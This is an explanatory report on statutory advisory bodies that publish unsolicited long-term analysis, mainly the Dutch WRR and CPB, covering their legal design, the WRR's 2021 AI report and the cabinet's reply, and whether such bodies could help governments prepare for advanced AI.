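# Independent Statutory Bodies That Give Unsolicited Long-Term Advice, and Their Use for Advanced AI

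## What unsolicited advice is and why governments might need it on AI

Democratic governments appoint expert councils, commission reviews and fund research institutes to advise them, and a minister usually sets the question. A few public bodies, however, have a legal right or duty to publish long-range analysis that no minister asked for. The Netherlands has the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) and the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB). The United Kingdom has the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent fiscal institution, which means a public body that forecasts or assesses public finances free of ministers' control. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner. All four are statutory bodies, which means an act of parliament creates each one and sets its tasks, so formally closing it takes another act. Whether such a mandate would help governments prepare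 for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question.

Requested advice answers a question from government or parliament. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series, and the writers had full discretion over the content but made no policy recommendations. Unsolicited advice is advice or analysis that a body publishes on a subject it chose itself. In December 2001, for example, the Dutch Council for Public Administration issued an uninvited opinion on the law governing advisory councils, and the interior minister wrote to parliament about it the following April (Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2002). A standing duty to report legally requires a body to publish on a broad subject at set intervals but lets it decide the contents. The OBR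 publishes its regular reports on the public finances under such a duty. A minister who would rather not hear about the subject cannot prevent the report by not requesting it, and the body need not justify raising the subject.

An advisory body publishes advice and someone else decides what to do, whereas a regulator can itself forbid a product or fine a company. US law makes this division explicit for federal advisory committees. According to PolicyRisk's *Establishment and Purpose of Advisory Committees*, the statute limits the committees to giving advice unless a law or presidential order provides otherwise, and leaves decisions to the President or a federal officer. This lack of power makes it easier for a parliament to leave an advisory body alone, because a mistaken report binds nobody.

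### Why governments may not ask

The Dutch Framework Act on Advisory Bodies (*Kaderwet adviescolleges*, 1996) lets expert councils advise ministers on their own initiative. According to the government's third review of the act, *Evaluatie Kaderwet Adviescolleges* (2011), this power is mainly for developments in society that ministers and parliament do not yet sufficiently recognise.

Research on why governments neglect the long term has focused most on elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. An incumbent who understands this will underspend on preparation and have little use for advice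 that recommends it. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, identifies two obstacles besides electoral risk: the long-run effects of a policy are hard to predict, and governments may lack the institutional capacity to act on them.

The argument from short-termism needs qualifying, though. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that voters care more about preparedness than legislators assume. Voters may still fail to reward it at elections, because someone who favours flood defences may not notice the flood they prevented. *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) traced much of the public's bias towards the present to uncertainty, and little of it to impatience. People doubt that a policy will have its promised effect many years on, and that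 later politicians will stick to it. Credible public analysis can ease the first doubt, but it can do much less about the second. Democracies also differ substantially in how far they invest in the long term, according to *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs, 2016), so institutions may make a difference.

A harder objection is that the "presentist bias" of democracies is deliberate and calculated, which is the policy scholar Jonathan Boston's view according to a summary by FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development. If that is right, ministers already know what they are neglecting, and another report will not change their minds unless they have to answer it in public.

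Departmental boundaries are another obstacle, and perhaps a more important one for AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats general-purpose AI as infrastructure that cuts across sectors, which makes governing it structurally different from governing a tool built for one sector. A health ministry may ask about diagnosis and a finance ministry about productivity, but no one is responsible for asking what happens when hospitals and banks rely on the same few models. The Dutch experience suggests that ministries do not fill such gaps unprompted. *Evaluatie Kaderwet Adviescolleges* records that Dutch ministries paid too little attention to strategic knowledge, seldom put the same question to several councils, and often sent the strategic councils unfocused questions.

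Ministers may also avoid asking questions whose answers could embarrass them. A minister who has promised that AI investment will create jobs has little reason to commission an estimate of how many it will eliminate. Direct evidence of this motive is scarce because questions that are never asked leave no record, but the drafting of the Dutch act hints at it. The government let councils volunteer advice only to the minister, arguing that unsolicited advice to parliament could disrupt or interfere with political decision-making.

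### The dilemma of control

The longer a question about a new technology goes unasked, the harder it is to act on the answer. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life a government could steer it easily, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users have built around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) applies to AI Collingridge's remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They note that AI capabilities improve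 from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

Collingridge thought governments should keep decisions correctable rather than seek better forecasts. As Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring choices whose errors show up quickly, and favouring those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Collingridge also listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible technology. Large AI data centres show all four. AI models are a mixed case, since a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download. On this view, an advisory body is useful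 for pointing out which decisions will be hard to undo, which it can do without knowing what AI will look like in ten years.

Critics object that Collingridge drew too simple a line between the early and late stages of a technology, because engineers and society shape it together throughout its development. Genus and Stirling add that he paid too little attention to institutions. The dilemma explains when advice is most useful, but not who should give it. Collingridge thought experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the governments and large organisations that commission them. That is a reason to want advisers who choose their own questions, but also to avoid relying on a single body.

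A second, more practical literature concerns anticipatory governance. David Guston, writing about nanotechnology in the United States, defined it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston elsewhere describes its three activities as foresight about plausible futures, engagement of the public in deliberation, and integration of social science and the humanities with laboratory work. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, it means the systematic use of methods such as horizon scanning, trend analysis and scenarios. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) emphasizes steering AI before investments, access rules and dependencies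 become hard to change.

These definitions all involve preparing for several possible futures and adjusting policy early, before effects are certain. A scenario, in this sense, is a worked-out possible future used to test a policy, and it need not be the most likely one. For AI development to 2030, for instance, Bengio and colleagues considered a slowdown, a continuation of current rates, and a dramatic acceleration if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A ministry can check whether any plan would still work in all three. Guston also responds to critics who argue that practitioners of anticipatory governance are so close to technologists that they share the technologists' overconfidence. That worry applies with some force to AI, because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

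Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and successors that could match or exceed human experts at most work. Early advice could affect what governments spend on computing infrastructure and retraining. It could also affect how they tax, since revenue from taxes on wages may change if AI does more of the paid work. Safety law could be affected too. Some current rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which may undermine such thresholds. Early advice could also help with emergency planning, because a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and one fault could disrupt all of them at once.

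### Six design features

A right to give unsolicited advice has little value by itself. Its value depends on six features of a body's design: its legal basis, its choice of subject, its access to information, its right to publish, the government's duty to respond, and the protection of its appointments and budget. The Dutch Framework Act is a useful example because it covered 26 standing councils in 2010 and successive reviews have compared its text with practice, though it does not govern the WRR or the CPB.

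If an advisory body has no legal basis, a minister can close it by letter. Article 4 of the Framework Act therefore requires a statute for every standing council, though a royal decree is enough for a temporary one. Closing a statutory council requires a debate in parliament, which delays the closure but may not prevent it. A companion act of 1996, nicknamed the "desert law", abolished the existing standing councils from January 1997 and spared only a few institutions, including the WRR. The Netherlands had 119 external advisory bodies in 1995 and 23 standing councils in the years after the reform.

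A body that cannot choose its subjects will miss whatever the people setting its questions overlook. Article 18 lets a Dutch council advise the minister on its own initiative, provided it announces the plan at once. But under Article 26 the minister sets the council's annual work programme and may change it, and half of respondents to the 2011 reviewers' questionnaire reported that ministers did change it. Councils can also leave their right to give unsolicited advice unused, which a standing duty to report would not allow, and they were slow to use it. Unsolicited advice was rare between 2001 and 2004 and made up only about 15% of all advice by 2010.

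A body that is free to choose its subject but has no access to inside information can only repeat what is public. The Dutch councils may question officials, but only those the minister designates. For AI, even full access to the civil service would not be enough, because the companies hold much of the important information. They know which data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading firms also have internal systems more capable than anything on sale.

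The right to publish protects against a minister withholding an unwelcome report or releasing it on a day when it will get little attention. The Framework Act has no article on publishing advice and leaves the matter to other law.

A government can ignore even a published report if it doesn't have to answer it. A duty to respond requires it to reply publicly. A stricter version, comply or explain, requires the addressee to follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. Article 24 gives Dutch ministers three months to send both houses of parliament their position on requested advice and on unsolicited advice about the main lines of policy. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the minister conceded that replies mostly miss the deadline and that the councils find their quality inadequate. The minister proposed fitting the advice more closely to the political agenda.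 That might well produce faster replies, but it would also discourage advice on matters outside that agenda, which the power to give unsolicited advice exists to produce.

Lastly, a government that can replace a council's members or cut its funds can control its advice without censoring it. The Framework Act gives members terms of up to four years, renewable twice, and allows dismissal against their will only for unfitness, incompetence or other weighty reasons. It protects funding less, since a council drafts its own budget but must work with whatever the budget law provides. In 2005 the Dutch cabinet required the advisory councils to save a combined €5 million a year. *Evaluatie Kaderwet Adviescolleges* reports consequences ranging from cheaper printing and a hiring freeze to a proposal to abolish a council.

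## The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR)

The WRR is a small council of professors, supported by a research staff, that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions that cut across ministries. A provisional council began work in 1972, and parliament made it permanent with an establishment act, the *Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1976). The council says in *Task and position* (WRR) that it aims to question assumptions and problem definitions that people often take for granted. *The political adoption of expert advice on cross-cutting policy issues* (Arts, 2024), a Leiden University master's thesis, counts 109 main reports since 1974 and notes that most of the council's advice is unsolicited.

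### The establishment act

Of the six design features, the act is strong on choice of subject and access to information inside government, but weaker on the government's reply and funding.

The council has its own statute, and Article 2 sets its tasks. It must provide scientifically grounded information on developments that may affect society in the longer term, and warn in good time of contradictions and likely bottlenecks. It must also develop a framework that helps the government set priorities and keep its policies consistent, and propose ways to repair structural weaknesses in futures research and long-term planning. The act does not specify how often the council must publish, so the council has no standing duty to report, and nobody could hold it to a timetable if it neglected a subject.

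No article gives the council an explicit right to advise unasked, because no article provides for requests. In a Tweede Kamer debate in September 1997, Prime Minister Wim Kok confirmed that the council need not take up subjects the government proposes, and that parliament could not order a report either, even by passing a motion. Legally, a cabinet request to the WRR is only a suggestion. The council's advice is unsolicited by default, whereas councils under the Framework Act give unsolicited advice in addition to what the minister requests.

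The debate concerned an amendment, the *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1998). It kept the WRR outside the Framework Act and added an article under which the council sets its own work programme after consulting the prime minister, who must first hear the other ministers' views. Kok told the house that the council could still adopt a programme that did not entirely satisfy the prime minister.

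This freedom attracts complaints. Earlier that summer State Secretary Kohnstamm of the interior ministry had told the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* that the WRR was becoming a "political council", after its reports on health care and social security. Te Veldhuis, a liberal (VVD) member of parliament, largely agreed with him. Kok replied that a politician who could not cope with awkward ideas from an independent council was not worth much, and the house passed the amendment without a vote. The council was fortunate to have Kok's support, because the act gives the prime minister a good deal of influence over who sits on it.

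Article 3 provides for five to eleven members. The Crown appoints them for five years, renewable once, on the nomination of the prime minister and with the cabinet's agreement. The *Wet van 19 december 2018 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 2019) later allowed a second renewal for a chair who took over in the last year of a predecessor's term. The Crown can also dismiss members early, and the act, unlike the Framework Act, does not list the permitted grounds. The most recent appointment followed the usual procedure. According to WRR's *News*, the cabinet approved the prime minister's proposal to make Dirk Schoenmaker chair on 30 October 2026. The budget is even less protected, because the council is organisationally part of the prime minister's ministry and the act does not mention its funding. A cabinet could therefore shrink the council without amending the law.

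The WRR has much stronger rights to information than the Framework Act gives other councils. Article 8 obliges central and lower government bodies to give the WRR the information it needs. Ministers must also tell it in good time about the futures research they oversee, and about their assumptions and intentions for long-term policy. The WRR may also ask companies directly for information, but they can refuse.

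Under Article 13, the council's reports are public unless they contain confidential material. The council publishes them after the cabinet has taken note of them. The act sets no time limit for this, so the cabinet could in principle delay publication. In practice, the council decides what it publishes and when, according to WRR's *About us*.

The same page describes a legal duty on the government to respond publicly, in a memorandum to parliament. Article 12, as parliament passed it in 1976, requires only that the prime minister inform the council of the cabinet's findings and that the cabinet hear the council about them if the council asks. The article sets no deadline and does not mention parliament, and the amendments of 1997 and 2018 did not change it. Cabinets do send parliament their replies, but the duty to respond publicly may rest more on custom than on the wording of the act.

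### A study the cabinet asked for

The council's best-known work on AI was requested by the cabinet. The State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy made the request on 11 June 2018, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021). Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries backed it, according to Oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*. They wanted multidisciplinary research on how AI would affect public values. WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018) lists opportunities the cabinet saw, such as predicting crime and health risks and preventing pupils from dropping out of school. It also lists the cabinet's concerns, including discrimination, unwanted steering of citizens' behaviour, and how far people can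 check and correct AI systems.

The council could have declined the cabinet's request, but it accepted because the subject followed closely from its earlier reports on digital government (2011), robots and work (2015) and big data (2016). *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), the English edition of the report, states that the council determines the content of its publications and has outsiders review all of them before release. The cabinet had asked about the effect of AI on public values, and the council answered the broader question of how societies absorb such a technology and what governments have to do in the process.

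Nine ministries jointly asked the WRR to study AI, which is some evidence against the argument that ministers do not ask questions that cross departmental boundaries. But they asked rather late. At the project's opening meeting in October 2018, the science journalist Bennie Mols pointed out that a growing number of countries had a national AI strategy and the Netherlands had none. The WRR was free to choose its own subjects and might have started sooner. It had already published reports on related digital subjects, but it undertook a full study of AI only after the cabinet's request.

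It was also slow. The council published its report, *Opgave AI*, in November 2021, three years and five months after the request. The council interviewed more than 170 outside experts for the report, which took time.

### AI as a system technology

The central claim of WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* is that AI is a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Such a technology has many uses in very different domains, so nobody can predict all its effects. Its effects also depend on what a society builds around it. The car needed roads, filling stations, driving lessons and traffic law before it could change where people lived and worked. The report says the comparison helps the council look beyond current issues and draw lessons from history.

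From the way societies dealt with earlier system technologies, the council derived five tasks for government:

- **Demystification** means replacing exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears with a realistic picture of what AI is.
- **Contextualisation** means fitting the technology to its surroundings and the surroundings to the technology, so that something that works in a laboratory also works in a hospital.
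- **Engagement** means giving a voice to patients, employees, small firms and others, since large companies and governments are usually the first to use a new technology.
- **Regulation** means setting rules for AI and for the wider digital environment.
- **Positioning** means deciding how the country should cooperate, compete and defend itself internationally.

The council argued that regulating a new technology seems to lack urgency at first, so companies largely regulate themselves until use becomes widespread, and then government has to take charge. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that in the dilemma the early obstacle is the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects. The council thought lawmakers were concentrating too much on the technology itself, as in the European Union's draft AI Act, and too little on second- and third-order effects such as changes in employment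 and energy use.

The council's main institutional recommendation was a permanent "policy infrastructure" for AI. It reasoned that a single action plan would soon be out of date because nobody knows how the effects of AI will develop. It proposed starting with an AI coordination centre, backed by a ministerial subcommittee to give it political weight. According to *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga, 2023), the centre would let policy departments, regulators and executive agencies meet regularly, learn from each other and pool their knowledge.

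The historical comparison is useful because it directs attention to institutions, which officials can influence, rather than guesses about the next product. But it is also the part of the report most open to criticism. The council's definition of AI, taken from a European expert group, includes systems that act with some degree of autonomy. Earlier technologies such as the steam engine and electricity offer no precedent for that, or for AI that speeds up its own development. A government that planned only from these cases would expect adoption to take decades. A defender of the council could answer that even a very capable system has to get through procurement, law and staff training before it changes a hospital, and that these steps have never been quick.

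### How much the council foresaw

The council published its report a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several of its judgements have held up. The council predicted that AI would spread into more and more domains, and that government's role would grow as it did. It argued that a few large American technology companies had gained a lead in shaping AI, and that data from their own online services reinforced their position. It also insisted that AI needed continuous attention from the whole of government.

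It did much less to prepare ministers for advanced AI. The report makes ten recommendations, plus a final one on the policy infrastructure, and none of them deals with loss of control, where people become unable to correct or stop an AI system. Nor does any single out general-purpose models, which a few companies train and thousands of others build on. The council understood that AI as a whole has general uses, but it did not turn that into advice about individual models with general abilities, although OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, in 2020. The recommendations mostly concern organisations that apply AI to a particular purpose, and the people those applications affect.

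Very capable AI had come up at the opening meeting, where Catelijne Muller, a member of the European expert group, listed superintelligence among the areas where AI would have an impact. The discussion that followed treated AI mainly as a tool, and covered robot judges, school admissions and automated weapons. The task of demystification may also have drawn attention away from the subject. It involved warning against unfounded doom scenarios as well as inflated expectations, which is sensible but can lead officials to dismiss every severe risk as a myth.

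The council's sources may be part of the explanation. The people consulted for *Mission AI* included one researcher from Google Brain and several employees of Microsoft and IBM, but nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind. Most came from Dutch ministries, regulators, universities and civil society organisations. The council has a right to information from government, but this helped little with general-purpose models because companies were developing them.

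Judging the council by whether it predicted ChatGPT is rather harsh, however. Advice can be useful without a correct forecast if it helps government notice and react to surprises. By that standard, the coordination centre was the council's best idea, because a permanent group tracking AI across ministries would have been useful whichever systems arrived.

The council's right to choose its subjects also allows it to leave one alone, and it has been slow to return to AI given how fast the technology is changing. The English edition came out in 2023, after ChatGPT, but Sheikh and colleagues note that they adapted the text for foreign readers without updating it. None of the six latest items on the WRR news page at the end of October 2026 is about AI. They cover trade and innovation, ageing, adaptation to climate change, democracy in the "grey zone" between war and peace, a visit to Berlin, and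 the new chair. The news page doesn't list every publication, however, and the council may well address AI within wider studies.

### The cabinet's reply

The minister sent the report to parliament on 8 December 2021 and left the substantive reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's length and complexity. The next cabinet replied on 7 October 2022, almost eleven months after publication. If the Framework Act had applied, the limit would have been three months. The reply came more than four years after the original request and less than two months before ChatGPT was released.

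The Dutch cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022) thanked the council for a thorough report and endorsed its conclusion that AI is a system technology that fundamentally affects the economy and society. The annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, answered each recommendation in turn.

| Task | What the council recommended | What the cabinet replied |
|---|---|---|
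| Demystification | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government; build public understanding, starting with algorithm registers | Agreed; listed existing training for officials and promised a register, with a legal duty to use it later |
| Contextualisation | Choose a Dutch "AI identity"; train and certify people who work with AI | Declined to favour particular domains; agreed that skills matter, but promised no certification system |
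| Engagement | Help civil society organisations deal with AI; ensure feedback between developers, users and people affected | Agreed; pointed to existing programmes and the draft AI Act |
| Regulation | Draw up a broad legislative agenda; legislate on surveillance, data collection and concentrated power | Saw no use in broad choices in advance; agreed on the problem of power and relied mainly on EU law |
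| Positioning | Pursue "AI diplomacy"; defend the country against information warfare and limit trade in technology for digital dictatorship | Agreed on cooperation; pointed to existing export controls and investment screening |
| Final recommendation | Set up an AI coordination centre with a ministerial subcommittee | Chose a committee of senior officials and regular meetings between ministries |

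In its reply, the cabinet saw value in more coordination, but it gave the work to the Civil Service Committee on Digitalisation instead of a new coordination centre. The committee had started that summer with directors-general from nearly all ministries. Under it, officials would meet regularly on AI, gather signals from regulators and executive agencies, and keep track of relevant research. Much of this is what the council wanted a centre to do. But the cabinet's plan left out the ministerial subcommittee, where ministers themselves would have had to discuss AI. AI can also easily slip down the agenda of a committee that covers everything digital.

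On 25 January 2023, parliament's committee on digital affairs questioned the minister and the state secretary about the government's reply, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). In March, two members, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga, introduced a motion citing the council's call for a centre and its judgement that existing AI policy was inadequate. A published reply gives members of parliament something specific to criticise, even when the government rejects the advice.

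The government kept some of its promises fairly soon. It opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms in 2023. Progress was slower where the cabinet had relied on the EU. It had answered the recommendation on feedback partly by citing the duties that the AI Act would impose on high-risk systems. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but an amendment then postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The question of a dedicated institution also remained open, and a separate Dutch AI council was proposed in 2026.

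### Do cabinets follow the council's advice?

Arts's thesis extends beyond the AI report, covering 22 WRR reports published between November 2010 and February 2023 and their 73 main recommendations. The period begins with Mark Rutte's first cabinet, and he was prime minister throughout. Arts read the cabinet's reply to each report and coded every recommendation by hand as "accepted" (full agreement), "partially accepted" (agreement with some elements), "noted" (acknowledged without a clear view), "not accepted" or "no response".

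Cabinets accepted 41 recommendations fully (56%) and 22 partially (30%). They rejected six, noted two and ignored two. They accepted at least one recommendation from every report, fully or partially. Arts treats full acceptance as a sign of strong influence and partial acceptance as one of moderate influence, and concludes that the council greatly influences cabinet policy documents.

The results for digital subjects are much less favourable. Arts points to relatively high disagreement over four reports, on digital government, the internet, digital disruption and AI. A tally of the published codes shows that cabinets at least partly accepted 10 of the 18 recommendations in those four reports, against 53 of the 55 in all the others. Arts suggests that cabinets preferred to rely on existing institutions and policies, and found some of the digital recommendations vague or hard to carry out.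 With only four reports, the difference could be due to chance, but it is not encouraging for the WRR's prospects of influencing AI policy.

Arts also searched the records of the thirteen annual general debates held from 2011 to 2023, in which party leaders question the cabinet on its plans. Members of parliament don't have to mention the WRR in these debates, so a citation is a more voluntary sign of attention. They cited only six of the 22 reports, and none of the four digital ones. Searching only these debates misses committee work, such as the session of January 2023. Arts cites an official evaluation of the WRR, which found that people also refer to its reports years after publication and outside national politics.

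The harder problem is that a high acceptance rate doesn't show influence. A cabinet may accept a recommendation because it had already decided to do the same thing, or because the council chose advice it expected the cabinet to like. Arts concedes that a cabinet may agree with a recommendation in its reply without adopting it in policy, and that identifying the main recommendations took more interpretation than expected. The thesis also sets out to test whether permanent councils have more influence than temporary commissions, but its sample includes no temporary commissions.

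In its reply to the council's AI report, the Dutch cabinet promised to set up an algorithm register, as the council had recommended, but the report may not have prompted that promise. The cabinet supported it with a footnote to a parliamentary paper from the 2020–2021 session, which ended before the report came out. The training plans it cited under the first recommendation dated from September 2021, and the public-private AI coalition it repeatedly mentioned had existed since 2019. Where the council asked for something that would have required a change of course, such as a choice of domains, a broad legislative agenda or a coordination centre, the cabinet declined or offered a weaker substitute.

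The coding can hide such refusals. Arts counted six recommendations in the AI report, although the cabinet responded to eleven, and coded four as accepted, one as partially accepted and one as not accepted. The order suggests that the six are the five tasks plus the coordination centre. If so, Arts coded the recommendation on regulation as accepted, even though the cabinet wrote that it saw no use in making broad choices about regulation in advance.

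The council may still have had an effect. Ministers adopted its vocabulary, and support from a respected council can protect an existing plan from later cuts or neglect. But agreement alone does not show that the council's support had even this protective effect. Better evidence would come from comparing ministries' plans before a report with their actions afterwards. The strongest evidence would be recommendations that one cabinet refused and a later one carried out.

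## The Dutch Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB)

The CPB's legal basis is much less detailed than the WRR's fairly detailed statute, yet political parties ask the CPB to check their election manifestos and coalition agreements, while cabinets have declined much of the WRR's advice on digital subjects. The CPB forecasts growth and public finances, calculates the effects of proposed policies, and does research on subjects from taxation to schools. It does not plan the economy, although its Dutch name, Centraal Planbureau, means "central planning bureau". It is also an independent fiscal institution, a role it shares with the Council of State, which advises on bills.

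### An old act and ten instructions

The CPB dates from 1945, two years before its statute. The act of 21 April 1947 mostly concerns the Central Economic Plan, a forecast that the bureau still publishes every spring. It also provides for the Central Plan Commission, a group of outsiders who advise on the bureau's work. The act contains little about how the CPB should operate. According to the explanatory notes in Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012), the cabinet kept the act partly for historical reasons.

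The CPB's working rules are in the *Aanwijzingen* (Instructions for the Planning Bureaus), which Prime Minister Mark Rutte issued in February 2012 with the cabinet's agreement. They also cover two sister bureaus, one for the environment (PBL) and one for social research (SCP). Ministers and officials must follow them. But they are internal government rules, so a later prime minister could presumably change them with the cabinet's agreement and without a vote in parliament.

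Under the Instructions, a planning bureau is part of a ministry. For the CPB, this is the ministry of economic affairs. The minister controls the bureau's money and staff, and may give it any order that the Instructions do not prohibit. Most importantly, Instruction 4 prohibits any minister or state secretary from directing a bureau's research methods or the contents of its reports. According to the notes, "reports" has a broad meaning.

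Ministers have more say over the choice of subjects. Under Instruction 6, the director adopts the work programme each year after discussing it with the Commission and the ministers concerned and hearing the cabinet's views. The responsible minister may, within reason, name work that the programme must include. According to the notes, this balances the freedom a bureau needs with the guidance that keeps its work useful to ministers. The rule does not let the minister remove a subject, though enough compulsory work could have the same effect by leaving no time for anything else. *Onafhankelijkheid* (2018), the CPB's memo on its own independence, says without qualification that a ministry cannot influence the bureau's research programme. That may describe the bureau's practice, but Instruction 6 does not guarantee that much independence.

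Instruction 9 requires the bureaus to publish their results. When parliament has requested a report, the bureau sends it to the minister, who must pass it on at once and unchanged. The CPB has added its own rules for research that a ministry requests. It publishes within twenty days of finishing, and a ministry that wants a delay must give the director its reasons. If a result leaks, the bureau can publish immediately. These rules address quiet methods of suppression, such as holding a report back until after a debate.

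Under Instruction 10, the government budget pays for at least 80% of a bureau's work, and outside clients pay for at most 20%. The government money is a fixed sum not tied to particular assignments. The notes say that this sum should stay almost constant over long periods, but that this does not protect the bureaus from cuts.

Other safeguards concern appointments. The director serves a single seven-year term, so cannot seek reappointment, and is free to choose which researchers to hire. The cabinet appoints the members of the Central Plan Commission for four years, renewable once. The Commission picks the outside experts who review the CPB's scientific quality and policy relevance every three to five years.

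The Instructions give the CPB no right to information, whereas the WRR's statute requires government bodies to supply it. In practice, the CPB relies heavily on Statistics Netherlands, which lets it link detailed records on people and firms in a secure environment. It also gets data from international organisations and buys some. These sources are excellent for studying wages and firms' performance, but they are unlikely to help much in finding out what AI companies learn from their internal tests.

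### Parliament asks for a law

In spring 2012 members of the lower house questioned the government about the new rules. D66, a social-liberal party, objected that the rules also affected parliament's position and so needed a stronger form than instructions to ministers and officials. Its members asked whether the 1947 act was simply an antique. Since the government had already announced an amendment to the act, they proposed writing the Instructions into the act and extending it to all three bureaus, which they did not think would be much work.

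The interior minister replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2012), that this was neither necessary nor desirable. The minister argued that the Instructions already bound the government, and that internal rules may affect other institutions without a statute, as the lower house's rules of procedure can affect the government. The comparison is not very convincing, because the Instructions are supposed to protect the bureaus from ministers, and ministers can rewrite them.

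The Labour party asked whether the cabinet had considered replying substantively to every official publication of the bureaus. The minister saw no reason to, because ministers usually respond in policy letters and debates. The CPB therefore has no equivalent of the three-month deadline that applies to councils under the Framework Act. The liberal VVD asked why a report that parliament had requested must go through the minister at all. The minister answered that ministers are responsible to parliament for the services under them, and so handle the correspondence.

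Parliament had amended the 1947 act a few months earlier, in December 2011, to bring the appointment, suspension and dismissal of the CPB's directors into line with the general rules for civil servants. This made the CPB more like an ordinary part of the civil service, while D66 wanted to separate it further.

### The fiscal watchdog's missing permission

In 2012 a minister had called a statute for the CPB unnecessary, but a bill implementing the EU's revised budget rules raised the question again. The bill would forbid the bureau to take political instructions and would secure its access to adequate and timely information. In January 2025 the finance ministry asked the CPB whether it could carry out the tasks in the bill. The director, Pieter Hasekamp, replied on 4 February in the CPB's *Uitvoeringstoets taken volgen uit herziene Europese begrotingsraamwerk* (2025). He wrote that neither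 provision would change how the bureau worked, but he welcomed both because they would protect its independence in the long run.

Hasekamp also pointed out that the bill expected the CPB to attend parliamentary hearings and debates when invited, but that strictly speaking the legal basis for this was missing. The notes to the Instructions apply the general rules on civil servants' outside contacts to the planning bureaus. Under those rules the minister decides whether an official may speak to parliament, so a minister could lawfully have kept the CPB out of a hearing. In practice the CPB did not ask permission and met no obstacles, but Hasekamp still wanted the law to state that the bureau decides for itself.

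The letter also warns that the watchdog tasks had gradually taken up more staff and pushed out some other work. One task was to check each spring whether the budget matched the spending path that the EU had recommended. The CPB tried this in 2024 and found too little time between the cabinet's spring decisions and the EU deadline at the end of April. It managed only because the decisions that year were relatively few and not very complicated. Another task was to assess the national budget framework as a whole. Hasekamp supported leaving that to an existing study group of officials and experts, and warned that the CPB could not simply take it on with its current staff if the European Commission insisted.

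Each new standing duty to report takes up staff time that could have gone to questions nobody had thought to require them to study, which is a real drawback for a subject as new as advanced AI.

### Why politicians use the figures

The CPB's influence comes mainly from *Keuzes in Kaart* ("Charted Choices"), its costing of election manifestos. Before a general election, parties can submit their plans to the bureau, which compares them with its forecast for the economy and public finances if policy does not change. Because the bureau applies the same assumptions to every plan, voters can compare how each programme would affect the deficit, purchasing power or employment.

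Parties can also test ideas with the CPB in confidence, such as an opposition party's draft alternative budget. They may keep a disappointing result to themselves, but once they use a result in public debate, the CPB publishes the analysis, so they cannot quote one flattering number and hide the rest. Staff must disclose any political affiliation, and managers take this into account when they assign the manifestos.

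The arrangement seems to have public support. In its 2025 work plan, the CPB reports that it scored 7.2 in its 2024 reputation survey, up from 2021, and that Dutch people considered its costing of manifestos and coalition agreements clearly more important than before.

The most recent large example is the CPB and PBL's *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), which covers the agreement between D66, the VVD and the Christian Democratic CDA. The negotiating parties requested it. According to the analysis, the agreement would raise defence spending by €8.1 billion in 2030, cut health spending by €7.9 billion, and increase taxes and premiums by €5.8 billion. The deficit in 2030 would be 2.2% of GDP, slightly below the baseline of 2.4%. But public debt in 2060 would be 137% of GDP in the median projection, 19 percentage points above the baseline, partly because defence spending would keep rising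 until 2035.

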